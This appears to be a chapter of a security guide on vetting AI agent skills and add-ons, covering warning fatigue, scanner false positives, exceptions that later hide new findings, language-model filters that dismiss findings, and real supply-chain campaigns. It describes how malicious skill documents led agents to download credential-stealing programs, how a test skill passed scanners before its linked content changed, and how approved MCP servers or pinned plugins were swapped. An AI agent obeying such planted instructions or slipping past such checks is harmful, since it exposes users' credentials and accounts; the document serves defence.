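Permission prompts for AI agents have also been tested with software professionals. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks users for permission before it runs many commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. A controlled study provides better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway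 through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic used the result to argue for replacing prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Ordinary users may therefore do better, although the testers knew they were being evaluated. The study also does not separate habituation from discounting, since someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect another. Repetition within the session accounts only for the drop from 17% to 5%, as five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early.

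Users treat plans differently from command prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but plans come up less often and give users more to judge.

Showing people fewer identical warnings reduces habituation. A scanner shouldn't repeat a finding while the file is unchanged, and a sound exception helps because it removes a recurring false alarm that would dull attention to other warnings. Changing how warnings look slows the decline in attention but doesn't stop it. Warnings that give specifics, such as which key a script reads and where it sends the key, would also vary in content from one skill to the next. Vance and colleagues varied only the appearance, so the benefit of varying the content is a guess.

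### Warnings that arrive late

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes how Facebook used the same bug finder, Infer, at two points in its developers' work. The company first ran Infer every night on all its Android code, and the Infer team assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Almost none of the developers acted, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the findings were false. Facebook then kept the analysis and the false-positive rate the same but had Infer comment on each code change during review, and developers fixed more than 70% of the issues.

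The developers gave two explanations. When they get a report about old code, they have to stop working on one problem and recall another, whereas during code review they already have the change in mind. The report may also go to someone who never worked on the code, or the person responsible may have left the company.

Part of the difference may lie in the bugs themselves. Google surveyed developers who had just seen a compiler error and developers who had received a fix for the same kind of problem in finished code. The first group considered 74% of the issues real problems, and the second only 21%. Sadowski and colleagues attribute the gap to a survivor effect, in which testing and review usually catch the serious errors before code is finished and the remaining ones matter less. Google saw this on a larger scale in May 2009, when hundreds of engineers spent a week on warnings from the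 bug finder FindBugs. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports on 1,746, but fixed only 640.

This effect shouldn't carry over to malicious add-ons. A bug that has sat in working code for years without causing trouble is probably minor, but a skill can work perfectly for months while it steals credentials, so a finding on an old add-on deserves as much attention as one on a new add-on. A hub that rescans its skills can flag one long after the person who installed it has moved to another team.

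A team can counter the loss of ownership by showing findings to the person who asked for an add-on when it is installed or updated. For findings that appear later, the team needs a record of who is responsible for each add-on. A nightly report sent to everyone would repeat Facebook's failed arrangement, and people would be even less likely to recognise a problem as theirs.

### A forecast for an add-on scanner

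Suppose a team scans 200 new or updated skills a month with skill-vetter and shows each block as a warning that the person installing the skill can dismiss. At the 0.16% base rate and 2.3% precision worked out earlier, the team will see about 13 warnings a month, with one correct warning every three or four months.

Coverity's customers gave up on a tool when the first few findings were false. The chance that this scanner's first three warnings are all false is 0.977 × 0.977 × 0.977, or about 93%. The chance that the first 30 are all false is about 50%, and it would take more than two months to receive that many. Most users will therefore form their opinion of the scanner before they see a correct warning.

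The studies give very different estimates of how likely someone is to act on the one true warning in about 43.

| Basis of the estimate | Share of true warnings acted on |
|---|---|
| Probability matching as in Bliss and colleagues, extended to 2.3% | about 2% |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% |
| Anthropic's testers early in a session | about 17% |
| Habituation alone, from the model by Vance and colleagues, after 42 warnings | about 72% |

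The 72% is too optimistic because it leaves out distrust. The students in that experiment saw a forbidden permission on every third list, while the scanner's users would see a real attack a few times a year. The 2% is a long extrapolation, since Bliss and colleagues tested nothing below 25%. Anthropic's testers were closest to the situation of someone installing a skill, because they too had to judge a technical message while trying to finish other work.

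After two or three months, people will probably act on 2% to 17% of the true warnings. Even with skill-vetter's benchmark recall of 93%, the team would then stop only about 2% to 16% of malicious skills.

The forecast is less bleak for a team that uses the scanner to find risky skills as well as attacks. By Xiong and Zhang's milder standard, between a quarter and a half of the flags from ClawHub's scanners were false, which is close to the level at which Coverity's customers began to lose patience. But the readers decide which standard applies, and someone who wants to install a weather skill will probably consider a warning about its API key a false alarm.

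### Where the forecast may fail

Developers can scroll past a warning, but someone has to respond when a scanner blocks an installation. Google's developers ignored compiler warnings, so its compiler team fixed every existing instance of a problem and then made the new check for it stop the build. But Google allows such checks no effective false positives. When nearly all blocks are false, people need a way past them and will take the easiest one.

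Permission prompts also stop work until someone answers, and people nearly always say yes. Many users then turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules cover any Python or Node program, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Blocking may therefore lead people who would have ignored warnings to write hasty exceptions instead, so a team that blocks should watch how many exceptions people write and how long they spend on each.

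Missing an attack also does more harm than missing an ordinary bug. Reading a finding is worthwhile if the chance that it is true, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, exceeds the value of the time spent reading it. At 2.3% precision, the loss has to exceed about 43 times the value of that time. If a check takes 20 minutes, that is about 14 hours of work, and stolen credentials can easily cost a company more. So people can have good reason to read a warning even if they believe it is almost certainly false. This assumes that the reader always recognises an attack. If a tired reader recognises one in five, the threshold rises to about 70 hours. The person who spends the 20 minutes is also often not the one who would bear the loss.

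Facebook's experience suggests that specialists tolerate more noise. The company accepts more false positives from Zoncolan, its security analyser, than from its other tools, and security engineers see all of Zoncolan's alarms. When a code change introduces a problem, an on-call engineer checks the alarm first, unless its category is reliable enough for the tool to comment to the developer directly. People acted on about 80% of the reported problems, so at most about 20% were effective false positives. We can't conclude from this that specialists would keep reading at a precision of 2%.

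Findings also carry more information than the laboratory alarms, so a reviewer can dismiss a familiar finding in seconds and open the one that looks odd. This works only if the attack looks odd, which it doesn't in the weather example.

A small team, such as the one with 60 skills and about four blocks, may see too few warnings to get used to them, but the first three would still very probably be false.

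A team can replace the forecast with a measurement by using the design of the study with paid testers. It adds a few harmless imitations of malicious skills to the ordinary queue, ensures that approving one installs nothing, and counts how many the reviewers stop. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not when. If reviewers stop 3 of 20, the estimated stop rate is 15%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 36%. The test also changes what it measures, because adding five imitations to every 100 real blocks raises the share of warnings that deserve a refusal from about 2% to about 7%, and people who adjust their responses to that share should start reading more of the warnings.

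## Choose between fixing the add-on, correcting the rule and granting an exception

An exception is the quickest way to get rid of a recurring false alarm, but often not the best. If an add-on does something it has no reason to do, somebody should repair or remove it. If a rule wrongly flags every skill that logs in to its own service, correcting the rule once avoids dozens of exceptions. An add-on should stay blocked until somebody can tell whether the finding is harmless.

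### Four questions for one finding

A reviewer can choose among these outcomes by asking four questions in order.

1. Is the behaviour real? The reviewer opens the file at the place the finding gives and checks whether the code or instruction does what the finding describes. If the scanner took an example in the documentation for a command, the team should correct the rule. If the reviewer can't tell, perhaps because part of the code is missing, the team holds the add-on.
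2. Does the add-on's stated purpose need the behaviour? If not, the team removes the add-on or, if the author evidently meant no harm, gets it fixed. A fix is also right when the purpose needs only a narrower version, such as reading one file where the script reads a whole folder.
3. Can the team change the rule so that it separates this case from a harmful one? The difference has to lie in something the scanner can read, such as the address to which a script sends a key. If it does, the team corrects the rule and reruns it on its labelled test set to make sure that it still catches the malicious add-ons.
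4. Who bears the harm if the judgement is wrong? If the loss would be small, or would fall on people who have agreed to the risk, the team can grant an exception. If it would fall on others, such as customers whose records the agent can open, the team holds the add-on until it has evidence that doesn't come from the add-on's author.

A reviewer needs more evidence to call a finding false than to call it true. One way of triggering a bug proves a warning right, but dismissing the warning means claiming that no such way exists, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out. One of its examples is an Android audio driver that checks that a user-supplied number is at most 16 before using it to fill a 16-entry array. The check is right above the loop, so a warning about writing past the end of the array looks false, and both a language model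 and human reviewers had missed the bug. But the driver cuts the number from 64 bits to 32 after the check, so a certain large negative number passes the check, becomes 17, and makes the loop write past the end. A reviewer who reads only the flagged lines of a skill can make the same mistake.

Many teams use a vendor's scanner and can't edit its rules. They can report a faulty rule to the vendor and grant an exception in the meantime. For teams that can edit the rules, a careless correction can do more damage than a careless exception because it applies to every add-on.

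A hold needs a deadline and a named person responsible for resolving it. During the hold, the add-on stays blocked, or switched off if somebody has already installed it. If the team leaves it running while nobody is working to resolve the hold, the team has granted an unrecorded exception.

### Two findings

The weather skill reads the forecast service's key and sends it to that service. The scanner correctly reports credential access, but the skill can't fetch forecasts without it. A better rule could distinguish this from theft by checking the address that receives the key against a list of allowed addresses for that key. The team should write the list itself rather than take it from SKILL.md, where an attacker would declare their own address. The corrected rule no longer flags the forecast key, but it still flags the later update that sends the email key to an unrelated address.

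If the team can't change the rule, it has to ask who a mistaken exception would harm. If the team is wrong about the forecast key, it would lose a key that it can cancel in minutes, so an exception is reasonable as long as it covers only that key.

The second finding concerns an invented skill that converts videos. The instructions in its SKILL.md have the agent download a converter from somebody's GitHub repository and run it, and the scanner reports remote code. The report is correct, and the skill does need a converter. But no change to the rule would separate this download from the fake "prerequisite" in the ClawHavoc campaign, because both commands fetch and run a program that can change after the scan. If someone wrongly judges the download safe, a stranger's code runs with the agent's access to the whole team's accounts.

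The reviewer then notices that the repository's owner has since renamed their account. On GitHub, somebody else can sometimes register the old name and recreate the repository, so that the old address delivers their files instead. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven repositories open to this takeover, with 121 listed skills pointing to them. The most popular skill had 2,032 downloads. The researchers registered the old account names themselves to keep attackers out. The team should therefore hold the video skill. It can end the hold by storing a copy of the converter that it has checked and changing the instructions to use that copy. This fix removes the finding, so the team needs no exception.

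### Exceptions in place of repairs

Developers often use exceptions for warnings that are correct. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) examined 1,425 open-source Java projects that use the bug finder FindBugs or its successor SpotBugs. Developers had suppressed warnings in configuration files in 168 projects and with annotations in the code in 91. After splitting broad entries into single warning types, the researchers had 8,298 suppressions from configuration files and 2,943 from annotations. Two of the researchers read a sample of 368 from the configuration files and 340 from the annotations, along with the relevant code, and assigned a reason to each.

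| Reason for the suppression | Configuration files | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misidentified the pattern (false positive) | 5% | 4% |
| The tool's assumption doesn't hold here | 40% | 34% |
| The warning concerns test code | 7% | 16% |
| The file is outside the scope of the analysis | 21% | 11% |
| Postponed repair, easy | 14% | 28% |
| Postponed repair, large | 13% | 6% |

Only a small minority of suppressions hide false positives in the strict sense. Liargkovas and colleagues classify 27% of the suppressions in configuration files and 34% of those in annotations as technical debt, meaning that the tool found a genuine problem and the developers hid the warning and put off fixing it.

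The share of false positives is small because Liargkovas and colleagues define them narrowly. They put a warning in a separate group if the tool recognised the pattern correctly but was wrong about its importance. FindBugs, for example, warns about a class that defines its own equality test without a matching hash code, though some classes don't need one. Adding this group to the false positives gives 45% and 38%, much closer to the 34.4% that Hu and colleagues (2025) found in their study of suppressions. Differences between the tools and projects may explain the remaining gap. Most harmless findings on skills would also belong in this group, because the scanner correctly reports what the skill does, such as the weather skill reading a key.

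The researchers inferred the reasons from the code and didn't ask the developers. However, they agreed on 84% of the configuration entries and 91% of the annotations before discussing the rest. In the configuration files, 22% of the suppressions concerned style, 22% bad programming practice and only 4% FindBugs' security category. The share of postponed repairs among security exceptions could therefore be quite different.

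A team should still record such decisions as repairs with a due date. If it labels them as false positives, nobody has a reason to return to them, and the rule looks less accurate than it is. If someone outside the team wrote the add-on, a repair means asking the author for a change, keeping a corrected copy, or choosing another add-on.

Liargkovas and colleagues' advice to configure the tool to skip test code and other irrelevant files doesn't carry over to add-ons. Such files account for 28% of the suppressions in both samples. Customers never run the tests in a Java project, but an agent can open or run any file in a skill's folder, so an attacker who knows that a scanner ignores folders named "tests" can put the harmful script there.

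### Checking a skill against its repository

The skill's folder may not contain enough to show whether the skill's purpose explains its behaviour. Many skills belong to a larger software project, and Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether examining the rest of the project helps. They collected 238,180 distinct skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub, and compared the hubs' own scanners with Cisco's skill-scanner and a prompt they wrote for GPT-5.3. The table shows the share of skills each one flagged.

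| Scanner | ClawHub | skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | 41.9% | – |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | – |
| Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.8% |
| Snyk | – | 7.7% |
| Socket | – | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.3 with the researchers' prompt | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |

Some of the difference between the hubs may come from the skills themselves, because 44% of ClawHub's skills contain scripts, compared with 12% to 16% elsewhere. But scanners also give different results for the same skills. All five scanners used for skills.sh checked 27,111 of its skills, and at least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them. Of those, 6,032 (72%) were flagged by only one scanner, and 33 by all five. GPT-5.3 flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, while Cisco's scanner flagged 10% of those that GPT-5.3 flagged. A reviewer therefore can't dismiss a finding because other scanners passed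 the skill, since they usually do so whether the finding is true or false.

For the repository check, Holzbauer and colleagues drew 3,000 cases from skills that both Cisco's scanner and GPT-5.3 had rated as serious risks. Each case paired a skill with a repository that contained it, and they could copy the repository for 2,887. A language model then read up to 200 lines of SKILL.md and the project's README, and up to 100 lines from each of three other files. It judged whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project looked malicious. About 72% of the skills matched the project's subject at least moderately. Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. The check cost about one cent per case.

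The 15 cases (0.52%) are those where the skill fits its repository but the repository looks suspicious and isn't a security tool, so the 0.52% doesn't measure how many of the skills are malicious. Another score, which combined the skill's fit with the repository's age, activity and popularity, was low in 121 cases (4.2%), but a low score alone didn't make a case suspicious. Those 121 cases could include a malicious skill placed in an unrelated project.

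Holzbauer and colleagues also checked few cases by hand. Of the 20 repositories they selected, 18 were still online, and two reviewers judged all 18 benign. With a sample that small, up to about 18% of the flagged repositories could still be malicious. They did not try the method on skills known to be malicious, so nobody knows how many it would miss. They left out ClawHub, where Koi had found hundreds of malicious skills, because its skills have no GitHub repository to compare. They also warn that an attacker could write a repository whose documentation and code look harmless.

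The check helps answer the question about purpose. If a database company's repository contains a skill that opens database connections, a finding about those connections is probably harmless. But a repository is the author's own account of the skill, so it can't justify an exception when a mistake would hurt other people.

### A correct alarm on a trusted update

3CX, which makes telephone software for businesses, dismissed a correct alarm in March 2023 partly because other scanners had found nothing. Attackers whom several security companies link to North Korea had broken into two servers where 3CX built its software, according to Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*. They added a backdoor to its desktop app, and 3CX sent the altered app to customers in ordinary updates. More than 600,000 organisations used 3CX's software.

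On 22 March, SentinelOne (2023), a security company whose product watches what programs do as they run, began to see a spike in detections of the app, which its product blocked and quarantined by default. TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that when customers asked about this on 3CX's forum, moderators seemed to blame an error by SentinelOne and referred them to that company. 3CX checked the app on VirusTotal twice, a few days apart, and neither check found anything wrong. Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes the chief executive, Nick Galea, as saying that such alerts were "not unusual for VoIP apps" (apps that make calls over the internet). According to SC Magazine's *Impact of 3CX supply chain attack still examined as company admits gaps*, he also said that the company hadn't acted on the first warning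 at once because it received so many. Meanwhile, ReversingLabs writes, many organisations and the firms that manage their computers put the app on their allowlists.

On 29 March CrowdStrike, another security company, gave 3CX full details, and CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Sophos published their findings. 3CX confirmed the attack on 30 March and told customers to uninstall the app. It first blamed a third-party library, but investigators later traced the backdoor to the build servers. ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack* reports a forum post in which Galea said that 3CX had learned of the issue on the evening of 29 March, but by his own account of the VirusTotal checks, the first warning came days earlier.

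3CX tried to check whether the behaviour was real by seeing if VirusTotal's engines agreed with SentinelOne. Those engines judged the file, but SentinelOne had reacted to what the app did when it ran. The app was fetching icon files with hidden data from GitHub as the first step towards installing a program that steals information, which no telephone app needs to do. 3CX may not have known these details before 29 March, but not knowing them was a reason to withdraw the update and ask SentinelOne. A wrong judgement harmed the customers, who were relying on 3CX's word.

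Blocking software also does harm: Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* mentions how painful false positives are when they block call centres, and a company that can't answer its phones will want an exception within the hour. Companies could still have kept the block in place, because 3CX had a web version of the app that needed no installation, which it recommended after confirming the attack.

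Hindsight makes the mistake look worse than it was. Galea was probably right that most alarms about such apps are false, and people rarely write about false alarms. But the alarms about this app had jumped in a single day, and a sudden change in a familiar program deserves more suspicion than a long-standing alarm. 3CX now has a forum section, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where customers post such alerts and staff take them up with the company that raised them.

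### Letting a model dismiss findings

A person can't answer four questions about each of hundreds of findings a month, so some scanners let a language model dismiss the ones it considers false. Each dismissal is an unrecorded exception that nobody approved, with no owner or end date. The model also discards true findings, which accounts for most of the attacks that AI-Infra-Guard and skill-vetter missed.

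Language models that filter out false alarms can also discard warnings about real bugs. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on ordinary program code at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The test used 433 warnings about possible crashes and memory errors, of which 105 were real bugs. Tencent's developers spend about 10 minutes on each warning, and a second reviewer rechecks every warning that the first calls false. The best filter, LLM4PFA, which some of the same researchers had developed, combines a language model with an analysis of the paths a program can take. Depending on the model, it removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and lost 12% to 25% of the real bugs. With a simple prompt alone, the models removed only 26% to 52% of the false alarms and lost 16% to 38% of the real bugs.

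Du and colleagues conclude that a filter could replace one of Tencent's two rounds of review but not both, because companies expect a filter to keep at least 90% of real bugs. The model's explanations also cut the time reviewers needed per warning from 10 minutes to about 3, even when the explanations were partly wrong.

A filter that removes some true findings can still be worth using. At the 0.16% base rate, skill-vetter would block about 15 malicious and 630 harmless skills out of 10,000. A filter that kept 88% of the true findings and removed 94% of the false ones would leave about 13 malicious and 38 harmless skills blocked, raising precision from 2.3% to about 26%. Reviewers who act on only 2% to 17% of true warnings at the lower precision might well catch more attacks with the filter, even though it removes two true findings.

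The rates in this calculation come from Tencent's own code, whose programmers weren't trying to deceive the filter, but someone writing a malicious skill can add an innocent explanation for the model to find. skill-vetter already uses a language model, so the same skills may fool a second one.

Li and colleagues found a safer division of labour. They used 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them real bugs, and compared filters in which the language model decides with their own system, EVIDENT, in which it doesn't. In EVIDENT, the model writes a small test program that sets up the conditions under which the suspicious code runs. A conventional analyser then works through all the values the inputs could take. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if the analyser rules out the error and the test program passes several checks, for example that the model hasn't narrowed the range of an input.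 Otherwise it keeps the warning. These are the results with GPT-5.5:

| Filter | False alarms dismissed, of 160 | Real bugs dismissed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | 123 | 11 |
| BugLens, an earlier research system | 127 | 14 |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |

With three other models, EVIDENT dismissed between 78 and 98 false alarms and still no real bug. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the analyser's results and let it make the final decision, it dismissed four real bugs, three of them because it got C arithmetic wrong. Forty bugs are too few to rule out that EVIDENT would lose several per cent of real bugs, and the checks can't guarantee that a test program is faithful to the original. EVIDENT had the lowest accuracy in the table, 71.0%, because it kept more false alarms. A team that chose the most accurate filter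 would get one that dismisses more than a quarter of the real bugs.

EVIDENT's method doesn't transfer directly because no analyser can prove that an English sentence in SKILL.md is harmless, but its principle applies to some findings. A model can propose that a finding is false because the file is identical to one a person has reviewed, or because the script contacts only the service that issued the key. An ordinary program then checks that claim, and the finding stays if the check fails or can't be completed.

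A team considering buying a filter should ask how many real bugs its test included. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a filter that removed 37 of 43 confirmed false alarms from real projects. The sample contained no confirmed real bugs, so the test couldn't show whether the filter would discard them. Results also depend on the model. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh et al., 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell to 0.372 on real-world code.

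The team should store every finding that its filter dismisses, whichever filter it uses, along with the model's reason and version, so that somebody can look it up after an incident. A random sample of dismissals, like a sample of passed add-ons, will almost never include an attack, so the team also has to test the filter on its known malicious skills.

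## How an old exception comes to hide a new problem

A reviewer who grants an exception judges an add-on as it is that day, but the exception stays in force while the add-on, the scanner and the team's other software change. In the weather example, a correct exception for the forecast key later hid the theft of an email key. The best evidence on how often old exceptions hide new findings comes from ordinary Python programs, whose developers weren't trying to hide anything from a scanner.

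### Tracing suppressions through ten projects

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, studied comments that suppress warnings from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for bugs and style violations. They found 7,357 such suppressions in 46 popular open-source projects, about one for every six files. They looked more closely at ten of these projects with long histories, whose newest versions contained 1,873 suppressions.

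Pylint has an option that prints every hidden warning with the line of the suppression that hides it. This let the researchers match suppressions to warnings in any version of the code. In the newest versions, 952 of the 1,873 suppressions (50.8%) hid no warnings. Another 45% hid one, and the most hidden by a single suppression was 24.

A suppression becomes unused when a developer fixes the problem and forgets to remove the comment, or when the tool changes. For example, Pylint's developers renamed the warning "broad-except" to "broad-exception-caught". The ten projects still contained 99 suppressions with the old name, and none of them had any effect.

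To follow suppressions over time, the researchers used the projects' histories in Git, which records each change to a program as a "commit" with its date and author. They examined up to 1,000 consecutive commits per project, beginning with the first that contained a suppression. They compared each commit with the one before to find suppressions that developers had deleted. They then added the suppressions still present at the end and used Git's history of each line to find the commit that introduced each suppression. This produced 2,146 suppression histories, and the researchers checked 20 at random and found no errors.

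The number of suppressions generally grew as the projects aged. When developers removed one, they usually did so fairly soon, but some suppressions from April 2015 in yapf, a Python code formatter, were still there in August 2023.

For every commit that touched a file with a suppression, the researchers then counted the warnings that the suppression hid before and after. If the number rose, the commit had produced a new warning that the suppression hid immediately, and the developer may never have known about it. The automatic search found 63 such cases. The researchers checked them by hand and rejected four in which a developer had only split one line into several, which multiplied an existing warning. The other 59 suppressions hid at least 184 later warnings that probably nobody had reviewed.

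Hu and colleagues give 1,537 as the total number of histories for this question and don't explain why it is lower than 2,146. About 4% of suppressions came to hide something new if the total is 1,537, and about 3% if it is 2,146. On average, 230.8 days passed between the commit that added the suppression and the one that produced the hidden warnings. The longest gap was 1,491 days, or about four years. In 36 of the 59 cases, the two commits had different authors, so the person who wrote the new code may not have known that the suppression existed.

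The count could be too low or too high. It misses any commit that removes one hidden warning and adds another, because the total stays the same. It may also include warnings that developers meant to hide, since someone who switches off a rule for a whole file may want it off for future code too, and the researchers didn't ask developers about their intentions.

### A file-level case and a line-level case

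One of the 59 suppressions is in a test file. Python programmers mark the private parts of an object with an underscore, and Pylint warns when outside code uses them. A comment on line 15 turns that warning off for the whole file. At first it hid three warnings, all about the same private function. Later a developer changed the tests to reach their data through a different private attribute, and the comment hid 56 more. The nearest new warning was 264 lines below the comment, so a developer working there would not have had the comment on the screen.

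These warnings were probably harmless, since tests often need to look inside the code they test. But the comment could hide a serious warning in the same way, because it applies to anything of that kind added to the file.

The other example is a comment that covers a single line, beside a method that writes log entries for a web server. It turns off the warning that a method's parameters differ from those of the parent-class method it replaces. For a time the comment hid nothing, probably because Pylint could not find the Python 2 module that contained the parent class and so had nothing to compare the method with. Then a developer, editing a line 29 lines further up, switched to the parent class in the module's Python 3 successor. The method and the comment did not change, but Pylint now produced a warning about the method, and the old comment hid it.

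### Broad suppressions and narrow ones

The table compares the scopes of the suppressions in the newest versions with the scopes of the 59 that later hid something new.

| Scope of the suppression | Present in the newest versions | Came to hide new warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 104 (6%) | 34 (58%) |
| Class | 7 (under 1%) | 2 (3%) |
| Function | 61 (3%) | 1 (2%) |
| Block of lines | 674 (36%) | 18 (31%) |
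| Single line | 1,027 (55%) | 4 (7%) |

The two counts come from different samples, so dividing 34 by 104 doesn't give the risk of a file-level suppression. The 1,873 suppressions are from the newest versions, whereas the 59 cases come from a stretch of each project's past. Buildbot, for instance, has 157 suppressions in its newest version but contributed only 13 histories. Two of the ten projects also account for 43 of the 59 cases, and five have none, so a different choice of projects could have given a quite different split.

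Still, the sampling does not easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 6% and 58%. We would expect a gap because a comment on one line can hide a new warning only if something changes that line's meaning, while a comment on a file hides every matching warning in code that people add later.

The table is missing the broadest exceptions because Hu and colleagues left out suppressions in configuration files. These cover a project's entire code, and 26 of the 46 projects use them. Teams that scan add-ons will often suppress warnings this way, since the comments inside an add-on belong to its author.

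### Five ways an exception comes to hide too much

The most obvious cause is an exception that covers more than the finding it was made for. In the file of tests, the developer switched a rule off everywhere because of three warnings about one function, and in the weather example, the reviewer switched a rule off for the whole folder because of one finding about one key. Even careful updates by honest authors can then add findings that nobody sees. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 876 commits in which developers had changed a skill to make it more secure, and compared scans from before and after each commit. The number of High and Critical findings from Cisco's scanner fell in 15.2% of the commits and rose in 12.5%. With Snyk's scanner, it fell in 10.8% and rose in 7.3%. Some of the new findings must be false alarms, but a folder-wide exception would hide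 the true ones as well.

An exception can also be tied to a name that stays the same while the thing it refers to changes. According to heise online's *MCPoison* (2025), until a fix in July 2025 the code editor Cursor checked only the name of an MCP server that the user had already approved. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry in a public list of software flaws, records that an attacker could therefore replace the approved command with a malicious one without triggering a new approval request.

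Exclusions based on file names have the same weakness. Sigma is a public collection of rules that search computer logs for signs of attack, and its maintainers add exclusions when a rule raises too many false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) traces nine years of changes to these rules and classifies 5,336 excluded file paths by what an attacker would have to do to use them. For 64.1% of the paths, a program with ordinary privileges only has to choose the right file name. Another 33.0% are in protected system folders, where an attacker first needs permission to write. Of those, 40% cover a whole folder tree or a similarly broad pattern, so an attacker who gets that permission has many places to hide.

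If a scanner's vendor extends a rule to cover a new kind of attack and keeps the rule's identifier, every old exception for that rule will also apply to the new kind of attack.

Another cause is a scanner that reports several problems as one finding. Someone who accepts that finding because one of the problems is harmless also accepts the others, including any added to the finding later. OpenClaw has a command that checks an agent's own settings. According to the *Security CLI* documentation, it reports each dangerous setting as a separate finding, even though the findings share one identifier. Accepting one therefore doesn't hide the rest.

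The same documentation gives a sample exception that may not be as safe. It hides a finding about plugin permissions if the finding's text contains "Enabled extension plugins: gbrain". The plural suggests that one finding lists all enabled plugins. If so, and a team later installs a second plugin that is listed after gbrain, the text would still contain those words, and the exception would hide the finding for both plugins even though the reviewer had judged only gbrain.

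Code that a reviewer accepted can stay the same while its surroundings change what it does, as in the example of the line-level comment in the web server. The same can happen with an add-on. Suppose the weather skill's error reports to the forecast service include everything in the program's environment. A reviewer accepts this because the only key there is the forecast key, which the service already has. A month later, the team adds a skill that makes payments. OpenClaw puts its skills' keys into a shared environment for the length of a run, so the error reports may now contain the payment key. Even an exception tied to the exact contents of the weather skill's files would still match, because those files haven't changed.

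A skill's surroundings change often. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) followed 3,159 skills in 856 repositories and found that commits that revise a skill also change the agent's configuration more often than other commits of similar size in the same repository. Most of the affected files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, hold standing instructions for the agent and lie outside the skill's folder. The surroundings can also include online content that the skill links to. In *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, Constantin (2026) reports that the security company AIR got a harmless test skill past the scanners in June 2026 and then changed the outside content it linked to.

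Finally, a suppression that no longer hides anything can later hide a new warning. This happened in six of the 59 cases in Hu and colleagues' study, including the comment in the web server. With add-ons, it can happen when a team deletes a skill but leaves its entry in the scanner's configuration. If somebody later installs a different skill into a folder of the same name, the old entry applies to it, although nobody has judged the new skill.

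If the scanner uses a language model, an exception that looks unused can start hiding a finding again without any change to the files, since the model's results can differ between runs. The model may not raise the finding on Monday, so the exception looks unused, then raise it on Tuesday, when the exception hides it again.

### When an attacker makes the change

The Python projects' developers had no reason to exploit a suppression, but someone who publishes an add-on may plan from the start to change it after people approve it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh in July 2026 that worked this way.

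On 2 July, an attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a new GitHub organisation with almost the same name. By 5 July, skills.sh listed the copied skills, which were still identical to the originals, and one of them showed 2,264 installs. On 6 July, the attacker added malicious code to the program in the same repository but did not change the skill documents.

The skills themselves became malicious on 11 July. The attacker put the same altered installation guide in seven places in the repository. Its normal setup steps included downloading and running a program that collected passwords and keys. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks and directed agents to the guide only if Paperclip wasn't installed or running. That day, the repository's leading skill was eighth on the site's trending list.

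Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the skills by 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report. By then the counters for the whole family of skills had passed 1.7 million installs, but the number of victims is unknown because the counters don't track individual people. The removal didn't affect copies on people's machines. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* says users have to delete those themselves.

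Zenity Labs doesn't report whether any victim had written an exception. A reviewer who read the skills on 5 July would have been right to call them harmless. If that reviewer had then put the publisher on an allowlist, the scanner would have hidden every finding from 11 July onwards. An exception to the remote-code rule for the skill's whole folder would also have hidden the new command. An exception for one finding in the main skill file would not have, because the command was in a different file.

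An exception matters only if the scanner catches the change, and this attack was hard to catch. The attacker also published two ordinary Python packages containing the malicious program, and people noticed both within two hours, but the skills stayed up for three weeks. Their harmful part was in a document that the agent opens only in certain circumstances.

Anyone who installed a skill before 11 July and never updated it probably kept the clean documents. Freezing an add-on at the version a reviewer approved is therefore a sensible protection, but it works only if the add-on stays at that version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, reports a flaw in how four major coding agents checked pinned plugin versions. The flaw let a plugin's owner deliver different code from what a reviewer had approved. AIR also says it found 925 skills whose repositories somebody could take over,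 the danger that led the team in the video example to hold its skill.

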